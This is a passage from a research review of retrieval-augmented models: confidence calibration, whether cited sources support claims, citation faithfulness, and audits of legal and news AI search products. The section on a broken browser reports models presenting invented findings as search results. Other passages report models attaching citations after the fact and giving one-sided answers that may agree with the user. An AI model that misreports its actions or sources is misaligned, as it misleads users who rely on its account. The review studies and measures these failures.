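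Search can similarly raise the confidence that a model states in words. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, looked at questions that a 3-billion-parameter model got wrong in all three setups. On Natural Questions, its average stated confidence in these wrong answers was 88% closed-book, 90% when the prompt let it search, and 95% after training to use search. Its accuracy on the full set also rose, from 15.5% to 43.1%.

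Training with a tool for running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, lowering confidence in wrong answers from 97% to about 87% on one set. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failed program usually returns an error, but a failed search usually still returns pages.

Extra passages can raise a model's confidence even when the right one is present. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two models of about 8 billion parameters a passage containing the answer, then added two irrelevant or merely related passages. On average, the models stated higher confidence, and their confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. The same paper reports an average calibration error above 0.4 for four small models using ordinary retrieval. Those models were badly calibrated, but without a closed-book comparison we can't tell whether the retrieved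 text was the cause.

### One helpful passage

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*. They asked models of about 7 billion parameters each question 16 times and measured a model's confidence as the share of its answers that agreed with the most common one. They scored this confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always 50% confident would score 0.25.

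| Passages in the prompt | English questions (Llama) | Chinese questions (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| One helpful, nineteen unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.075 |

A single helpful passage greatly improved the Brier score, and adding ten unhelpful ones made almost no difference. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right and nearly always sure gets a score close to zero. The scores also leave out questions that the models declined to answer.

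This may be consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding in *NOVA* that extra passages do harm, because the two papers use different baselines. Zhou and colleagues compare a mixed set of passages with no passages, while *NOVA* compares a mixed set with the helpful passage alone. A mixed set could easily be better than no passages but worse than the helpful passage alone.

Whether bad retrieval harms calibration can depend on how researchers measure confidence. When Zhou and colleagues asked the English model to state its confidence alongside its answer, ten unhelpful passages improved its Brier score from 0.445 to 0.139. When they measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers, the same passages made the score worse.

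Results may also differ because of the subject of the question. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tests models on forecasting, contrasts Xuan and colleagues' results with a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions. In its own tests, search helped with forecasts about macroeconomics and sport, but often made no difference to forecasts about politics and about science and technology, or made them worse.

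### Declining too often

Zhou and colleagues also found that unhelpful text made a model decline to answer more often, the reverse of what Joren and colleagues reported. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B on questions it could usually answer without sources. It declined none of these when given no text, 35.5% when given ten unhelpful passages, and none when one of the ten passages was helpful.

Declining more didn't make the model safer. About half of its refusals with unhelpful passages were on questions it could have answered, so it was poor at picking out the ones it didn't know. Among the answers it did give, the share that were correct fell from 41% to 17%.

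Different closed-book abstention rates explain some of the disagreement with Joren and colleagues. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question closed-book, so its abstentions could only fall, while Qwen declined just 2.7% of questions closed-book, which left little room for a decrease. Joren and colleagues also supplied a mixture of sufficient and insufficient text, whereas Qwen's abstentions rose only when every passage was unhelpful. The models differ greatly in size, and no study has run both on the same passages.

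To reduce needless refusals, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. If the model was confident without them, the system could ignore the passages and use that answer. It applied the usual rule for declining only when the comparison suggested that the model lacked the answer. When none of the passages helped, a simple uncertainty threshold made the untuned model decline 77% of the questions it should have answered. The two-step method cut this to 28% and raised the share of questions handled properly, by a right answer or a proper refusal, from 44% to 52%. The method requires running the model both with and without the passages, and it relies on the model's confidence without them, which can be misplaced.

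### Part of the evidence

Some questions take several facts to answer, and a search may find only the first. Suppose someone asks which county the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature was born in. The model needs to know who won, which town he was born in and which county that town is in. If the search finds only that Jon Fosse won, the model might guess the wrong town and confidently name the wrong county.

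Lathkar (2026) argues in *Anchored Confabulation* that one confirmed fact can be worse than none. The experiment used 160 three-step questions from MuSiQue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received retrieved text plus zero, one, two or three of the correct intermediate answers. Lathkar measured confidence from the wording of the model's answers, giving higher scores to those with few hedges and many specific names.

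The outcome measure is less direct than the paper's title suggests. Lathkar labelled the questions on which a more elaborate search method, using a graph of linked facts, would have produced a better answer. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen labelled question received a more confident answer than a randomly chosen question from the rest. A score of 0.5 means that confident wording is unrelated to whether the other search would have helped, and a higher score means that the model tends to sound surer when it would have.

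The score was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with all three. Lathkar interprets the rise with one fact as "anchoring", in which the confirmed fact commits the model to completing the chain from memory.

The evidence for that rise is weak. The paper's significance tests compare each score with 0.5, not with the score before it, and the rise of 0.043 is about the size of the sampling error in a single score. The paper proposes a general law that the score peaks when a third of the facts, rounded down, are provided. On four-step questions, where the law predicts a weaker peak at one fact, the score fell from 0.672 to 0.649. Llama-3.1-8B showed no peak at one fact, and neither did GPT-4o in a system that searched step by step. The fall to near 0.5 with all three facts is easier to accept, since a model given every fact has little left to guess.

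### When the browser is broken

OpenAI tested a case in which the lack of evidence should be obvious. It gave models questions that required a tool such as a web browser, then disabled the tool or made it return error codes. A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for instance by presenting invented findings as search results. OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. In a similar test with questions about images that the researchers had removed, the rates were 87% and 9%, respectively.

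These rates don't directly measure how often answers were false. A model that pretended to have looked something up could still give the right answer from training, and OpenAI could class the response as deceptive. OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure in training that also included broken tools and missing inputs. The results therefore show that a model can learn to report a failed search, but they are weaker evidence about failures unlike those in training.

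The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable and poorly specified questions. In cases that called for abstaining, o3 abstained 44% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 53%. An error code or a missing image is an obvious sign that something is wrong, but a page on the right subject can lack the answer without any such sign. The broken-browser result therefore probably overstates how well the model would handle an ordinary search that doesn't find the answer.

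## Do cited sources support the claims attached to them?

A model can cite a page that doesn't contain the answer it gives. If a search finds only an article on how the Nobel committee votes, the model can still write that Jon Fosse won and link to that article after the sentence. The only way to catch this is to open the page and compare it with the claim. Researchers who have done so, mostly using other models as judges, report that anywhere from 17% to 94% of citations support the claims attached to them. They tested different systems and used different rules for what counts as support.

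### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. The table shows an invented answer with four claims and five citations, labelled A to E.

| Claim | Cited pages | Full support? |
|---|---|---|
| Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. | A: the official announcement, which names him | Yes, from A |
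| He was born in Haugesund and writes in Nynorsk. | B: a local history page with his birthplace. C: an essay on his use of Nynorsk | Yes, from B and C together |
| *And We'll Never Be Parted* was first staged in 1994. | D: a list of his staged plays, without dates. E: a hotel's page about Bergen | No |
| His work has appeared in dozens of languages. | None | No |

Two of the four claims have full support, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Precision is harder to calculate because B and C each back only half a claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use this formula:

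citation precision = (F + P) / N

F is the number of citations that fully support their claim alone, and N is the total number of citations. P is the number of citations that partially support their claim, counted only when the claim's citations fully support it together and none does alone. Here F is 1 (A) and P is 2 (B and C). D doesn't count because its claim still has no source for the date. Precision is (1 + 2)/5, or 60%.

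A system can do well on one measure by neglecting the other. If it cited every page on the web after every claim, its recall would be high and its precision close to zero. If it kept only citation A, its precision would be 100% and its recall 25%.

The rule for partial support can also lower precision when an answer adds a better source. If the answer also cited a biography that gives both Fosse's birthplace and his language, B and C would stop counting, and precision would fall from 3/5 to 2/6.

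### Attributable to identified sources

The standard test of whether a page supports a claim comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Under this test, a claim is "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, if the system supplies a passage with it and an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this passage, [claim]."

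The reader first has to work out what the claim means in context. In one example, a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old". That sentence can't be tested on its own, so the reader has to interpret it as the claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (in February 1943) and the album's release date (in November 1968). The paragraph doesn't mention his age at the time, but it still supports the claim because the reader can calculate his age from the two dates.

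How much inference to allow between a source and a claim is a matter of judgment. To check its automated judge, *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's verdicts with those of two physicians on 300 cited medical claims and found 91.3% agreement. Many of the disagreements involved one-step inferences, such as the claim that "eGFR 72 requires no dose adjustment". The source for that claim advised against the drug only when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. An audit that relies on a strict model may therefore report more unsupported claims than a doctor would.

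By design, the AIS test does not check whether the source is right, so an answer taken from the hoax page about Murakami passes. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to a separate measure. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) measures both, first rating the credibility of the cited sites and then checking whether they support the assistant's statements.

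### The 2023 audit of search engines

Liu and colleagues ran the first large audit of generative search engines, which answer queries in prose with links. In February and March 2023 they sent 1,450 queries to each of four engines. The queries included real Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four people applied the AIS test to the answers and rated how helpful each seemed.

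| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Across the four engines, citations fully supported only about half of the sentences on average, and a quarter of the citations did not support the claims attached to them. YouChat often gave no citations, which lowers the average share of supported sentences considerably. For the other three engines, that share averaged 65%.

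In their audit, Liu and colleagues also required a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Some of the statements counted as unsupported are therefore ones that few people would want to check.

The more precise an engine's citations were, the less useful the engine tended to seem. The correlation was −0.96, though it rests on just four engines. Liu and colleagues think the cause is copying. Bing Chat's sentences were closest in wording to the pages it cited, and a copied sentence nearly always has support. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its search results, so its citations were accurate but its answer didn't address the question.

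Recall also varied with the type of question, averaging 63.4% on Google searches with a short answer and 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that when no retrieved page answers the question directly, an engine adds statements that have no source. If so, this is the same failure that Joren and colleagues later found with insufficient context.

### Audits of deep-research agents

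Since 2023, companies have added deep-research agents, which search for longer and write reports that can run to more than a hundred statements. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of product by putting 303 questions to nine systems in August 2025. There were 168 debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and the rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 then judged whether each source supported each statement, giving about 80,000 verdicts.

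Their "citation accuracy" is a similar measure to citation precision. It ranged from 40% to 68% for the ordinary search modes of Bing, You.com and Perplexity, while engines with the same names scored between 64% and 90% in 2023. I wouldn't conclude that the engines got worse, because the questions were different and a model had replaced the human judges. But the scores show no sign of the large improvement one might have expected after two years.

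The table shows results for the deep-research modes and for GPT-5 with ordinary search. "Unsupported" is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, including sources the system did not cite for that statement.

| System | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
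| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

GPT-5's deep-research mode did far better than the rest, with 12.5% of its statements unsupported. But its reports averaged 142 statements, so that rate still amounts to about 18 unsupported statements per report.

Some of the other figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's answers averaged 30 statements and about six citations. If 58% of those citations were accurate, the average answer had three or four accurate ones. But the audit classed only about seven statements per answer as relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, most answers contained no supported relevant statement. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements classed as irrelevant, a category meant for greetings and closing remarks. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3%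 in the table of results but 40.3% in the text. The judge's verdicts also correlated only 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 test cases. The gap between GPT-5 and the others is probably real, but there is little reason to trust the exact percentages.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models on 130 research questions. Software extracted every citation from the models' reports and opened the link. A model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

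| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These citations almost always link to a real page about the right subject, so they would pass a quick check. But for most of the models in the table, the page fails to support the sentence about half the time. HalluHard's results for GPT-5.2-thinking showed a similar pattern. Newer models don't always do better, since Opus 4.6 scored more than 20 points below Opus 4.5.

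### One answer, three scores

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy was much higher on an earlier benchmark, at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The models and questions were different, but different counting rules alone can produce gaps this large.

The invented answer about Fosse gets a different score under each of three rules. Its precision was 60% under Liu and colleagues' rule, which credits B and C because they support a claim together. Onweller and colleagues judge each citation separately and pass it only if the page contains every fact in the claim. Only A would pass, for a score of 20%. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also uses the term "citation precision", but its judge passes a citation if the source supports some key points of the statement. A, B, C and D would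 all pass, for a score of 80%.

The way citations are matched to sentences causes further differences. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues' software also applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation. Many people cite this way, but if the citation applies only to the last sentence, the others count as failures. The scores Onweller and colleagues report may therefore be somewhat too low.

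Dead links can bias results the other way. Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of pages that their software couldn't open, some of them behind paywalls. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited by commercial systems were fabricated, and it notes that a test of support overstates reliability if it assumes every address is real. If 10% of a system's links are invented and 90% of the rest support their claims, only 81% of all its citations do.

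### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search, capping tool calls (searches and similar actions) at seven levels between 2 and 150. The table gives the share of citations where the cited page supported the stated facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
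| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The cited pages stayed on topic, with relevance above 92% at every level. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, arguing that a model with more pages to combine more often mixes up which fact came from which page.

That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. An agent that searches more probably writes a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The paper describes no attempt to control for length or detail. The scores at two calls may also come from very few citations. GPT-5.4's 78.6%, for instance, matches 11 out of 14. But a small first sample can't explain GPT-5.4's later drop from 37% to 17%.

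The test doesn't measure whether a report covers what the reader wanted to know. A report based on two searches may leave out most of it, so these results don't mean that people should prefer an agent that searches twice.

### Medical answers

In 2025, Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, a system that tests whether the sources cited in medical answers support the statements attached to them. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises the results as showing that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models that retrieved documents. Full support is a demanding standard for a whole answer. If an answer contains ten statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being supported, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are supported.

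A more recent study found that the references themselves still have problems when models can search. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a preprint in which Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, a database of medical papers. The share with problems was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

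Invented references had almost disappeared, accounting for 0.6% of the errors, or fewer than one reference in 500. Another 77% of the errors were "misattributions". Yesil Science introduces these as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but its description of the results defines a misattribution as a valid PubMed number that leads to a different article. A model could name the right paper and describe it correctly, and the reference would still count as a misattribution if the number was wrong. The figures therefore show how often references contain errors, not how often the cited papers fail to support the claims.

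Yesil Science also concludes that popular topics are just as prone to these errors as obscure ones, because the difference was not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.052, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the study leaves open whether there is a difference.

### Did the model use the source?

Citation faithfulness is whether the model drew a claim from the page it cites, which is separate from whether the page supports the claim. Some researchers, however, use the term to mean support. For example, *MedAgent-R1* reports "citation faithfulness", but its physicians judged only whether the source supported the claim.

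Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was in the model's prompt, supports the statement, and causally affected it. In their example, a model gets the question "What is the capital of Germany?" with two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's nightlife. The model almost certainly knew the answer already. If it answers from training and then cites the first document because it agrees, the document supports the claim but the citation is unfaithful. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is unfaithful and the document doesn't support the claim. Wallat and colleagues call both cases post-rationalization.

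A faithful citation to the first document would look the same as an unfaithful one, so readers can't tell which it is from the answer alone. Their experiment was the original version of the planted-words test that Khan and Bhuyan ran on the Joker question. Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG, answered questions using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then planted a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", in a different passage and asked again. They counted only the cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

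The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Matching words alone are evidently not enough, and the passage usually has to be on the right subject too.

The 57% is therefore the share of planted passages that the model cited. The paper's summary wrongly implies that it is the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful. A model can cite several passages for one phrase, so it may have cited the planted passage in addition to the one it used. The planted words may also have influenced the answer, in which case the citation would meet the causal condition. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't verified their test's assumption that the extra text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

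They also tested only one model, Command R+, which is unusual because Cohere's prompt has it write its answer without citations first and then produce a version with them. This makes it easy to attach sources afterwards. In Khan and Bhuyan's later version of the test, far fewer citations moved.

A more direct test would change the fact in the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues propose this test but didn't run it. Lewis and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they swapped one year's Wikipedia for another's. Even this kind of test can miss a page's influence, because a model that could state the fact without the page may give the same answer when the page is removed.

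### Does it matter if the page checks out?

There is a good case that a reader who opens the cited page can ignore faithfulness. If the official announcement names Fosse, the reader has excellent evidence that he won, however the model came up with the name. In Feldman and Conee's terms, the reader's belief is well-founded even if the model's answer resembles Alfred's. Few people object when a writer writes a sentence from memory and looks up the reference later, as long as the reference is right. The AIS test also doesn't depend on how the claim was produced.

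If a model learned a fact in training and then found a page that supports it, the citation is unfaithful but arguably better than a faithful one, provided the page is independent of the training text, because the claim then has two sources instead of one. However, the cited page may well have been in the training text.

The argument is weaker for readers who check only a few citations. Suppose a model answers from memory and then attaches whichever page shares the most words with its answer. Its memory is right on well-known facts, and the page will usually agree, but it is often wrong on obscure facts, where the page may mention the same names without supporting the claim. A reader who checks two familiar claims and finds good support would be too confident about the rest.

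Checking the cited page also can't reveal what the model left out. A model that looks for sources that agree with a conclusion it started with could cite one favourable drug trial and omit three unfavourable ones from the same search results. Every citation would support its claim, but the reader would still get a false picture of the evidence. Venkit and colleagues found that between 55% and 95% of the deep-research answers to debate questions gave only one side. Their questions were phrased to favour one side, so the one-sided answers may reflect a tendency to agree with the user, but accurate citations wouldn't have prevented them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues for this reason that research agents should show contradictions between sources and link each key claim to its evidence.

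Some pages are also hard to check. Wallat and colleagues point to legal and medical documents, where a reader may need to understand the whole document to tell whether a passage supports a claim. A reader who doesn't understand it partly relies on the model having interpreted it correctly. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) adds that clinicians may not have time to check, and tests a format in which each claim comes with a word-for-word quotation from its source. Readers can then judge support much more quickly, though the model may still choose the quotation after generating the answer, as GopherCite did.

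Readers can also accept bad advice after judging that a cited source supports it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's help, and rated whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When they judged that at least one did, their rate of adopting correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but their rate of resisting wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. Because the physicians rated support themselves, some of the effect may run the other way, with those who already found the advice convincing more likely to see support in the source.

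## How often are AI search products wrong about law and news?

Companies sell AI products that look up sources before answering, and some have advertised them to lawyers as free of hallucinations. Several groups have audited these products by asking questions as a customer would and marking the answers by hand. In the main audits of law and news, the share of answers with serious faults ranged from 17% for the best legal tool to 76% for the worst news assistant. However, the auditors defined faults quite differently, and a true answer could still be marked as faulty.

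### The Stanford test of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both now sell chatbots that use RAG on their own legal databases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

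| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A practice question for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for support for the idea that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight meant for solar panels can face a theft charge |
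| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

The researchers pasted each question into LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they ran GPT-4 without access to outside sources and told it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

Magesh and colleagues first marked whether each answer was correct. One false statement made the whole answer incorrect, but a true, incomplete answer counted as correct. They then checked the citations in the correct answers. Suppose a tool answers that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The answer is "grounded" if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this. It is "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and "ungrounded" if it cites nothing.

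The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, so some hallucinations were true statements with a bad citation. It counted refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete, and only correct, grounded answers as accurate. The table combines the study's figures with the GPT-4 rates listed in AI for Lawyers' *Trust But Verify*. The last column is calculated from the others.

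| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three legal tools hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable than GPT-4 when it gave a full answer. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was that low only because it left most questions without a complete answer.

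The Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4, so these two rows are the closest comparison of one model with and without sources. Per hundred questions, Westlaw gave 10 fewer hallucinated answers than GPT-4, but also 7 fewer accurate ones and 17 more incomplete ones. If GPT-4 had withheld 17 of its answers at random, it would have had about 40 accurate and 35 hallucinated answers left, close to Westlaw's 42 and 33. Westlaw could therefore have fewer hallucinated answers mostly because it answers less often.

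That comparison is rough because the two systems may use different versions of GPT-4, and the instruction not to hedge probably made GPT-4 decline fewer questions. With 202 questions, the 10-point gap in hallucination rates is also only about twice its standard error. The gap between Lexis+ AI and GPT-4 is much larger, at 26 points, but LexisNexis hasn't disclosed enough about its system for anyone to tell how much of that gap comes from retrieval.

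Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include a mistake. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350 words and made errors at the same rate per word, its hallucination rate in the last column would rise from 21% to about 31%. Length could therefore explain almost half of the gap between the two.

### Real cases, wrong holdings

Many of the errors involved real cases. In one answer, Westlaw's tool stated that a lender's receiving the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as a return of part of the loan money. It cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. U.S.*, which deals with exactly this issue, but the Court held the opposite. A lawyer who checked only that the case was real and on the right subject would miss the error.

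Other mistakes came from confusing who said what. Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognizing players' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner. Another of its answers said Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching cars as still valid and cited the case that had overturned it.

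Because the products list the documents they retrieve, Magesh and colleagues could look for the cause of each hallucination. Some hallucinations had several causes, so the shares attributed to each cause overlap.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
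| Reasoned wrongly from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Better search would therefore do more for Lexis+ AI than for Westlaw, whose tool often had relevant documents and misread them.

The researchers also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer, and leaves out any case that Westlaw's database flags as no longer good law. If so, readers have no link to check for some of the claims most likely to be false.

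### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its main Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study, in May 2024, tested the company's Ask Practical Law AI instead. The company objected that this product wasn't meant for general legal research, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The objection was fair, because the product draws only on practice guides and similar articles by the company's own lawyers. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

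Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, replied in a post for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. He suggested that the study had used types of questions that customers rarely or never ask. His objection has some merit, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and don't present their rates as estimates for all legal queries. However, hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, including those from bar exam practice. Dahn's post doesn't include the company's test questions or define an accurate answer, so outsiders can't tell why the two figures differ so much.

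LexisNexis told LawNext that the study took "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination". The company had promised only that a linked citation leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues respond that, by that standard, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and still be "hallucination-free". LexisNexis also publicized the study's results in a notice on its website, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, claiming they showed that its product significantly outperformed Ask Practical Law AI.

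The claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations also depends on what counts as one. Dahn made the claim in an interview about the Westlaw tool, and added that the company didn't often see made-up case names or statutes. If only such fabrications count, the answer about *Robers* isn't a hallucination, and Westlaw's rate could be close to zero even though a third of its answers failed the Stanford test. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn proposes replacing "hallucination" with "errors" or "inaccuracies", because people often use the word only for fabrications. This would make claims about accuracy easier to compare and "nearly zero" much harder to defend.

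### Newer legal tools

LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the old one. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study also predates LexisNexis's Protégé, from January 2025, and the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released in August 2025. No one appears to have published results for these products on the same questions. They could be retested, because the researchers kept half of the questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them.

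Some evidence suggests that errors persist. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief can't show how often the tool is wrong, and courts normally have no reason to mention the tool when a brief is accurate.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested newer products, but none from the two market leaders. It put 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT, three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. Accuracy made up half of the score and required a substantively correct answer with no incorrect elements. The four products scored within four points of each other, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that they were more accurate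 than the lawyers.

ChatGPT's score suggests that a specialist legal product gave little advantage on these questions. But the products may use different underlying models, so we can't tell from this result what their legal databases contributed. The published results may also make legal AI products look better than they are, because vendors are more likely to withhold bad results than good ones. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results.

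### Finding the source of a news excerpt

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search products could identify news articles from excerpts. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the researchers randomly selected ten articles from each of 20 publishers and picked an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to eight products, for a total of 1,600 queries: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini. They asked each product for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

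The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, so wrong answers can't be blamed on articles being hard to find. A particular product might still have been unable to access an article, because some publishers block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In that case the product should have declined to answer.

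When the products couldn't identify an article, they tended to give incorrect or speculative answers rather than decline to answer. They also invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites. Licensing deals between AI companies and publishers didn't guarantee correct citations.

Paid products gave confidently wrong answers more often than their free counterparts. Their answers weren't necessarily less reliable, because a product that declines less often can get more questions wrong while getting a smaller share of its answers wrong. Someone who believes every answer would still get more false information from the paid products.

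The task is also unusual, since people seldom paste in a passage and ask where it came from. A product could fail this test and still report the news correctly. The results are most relevant to publishers, who want credit for their work, and to readers who want to trace a quotation.

### Questions about current events

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants' answers to questions about the news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 real audience questions, in 14 languages. In every prompt, they also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

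Journalists then marked 2,709 answers on five criteria, rating each as having no issues, some issues or significant issues:

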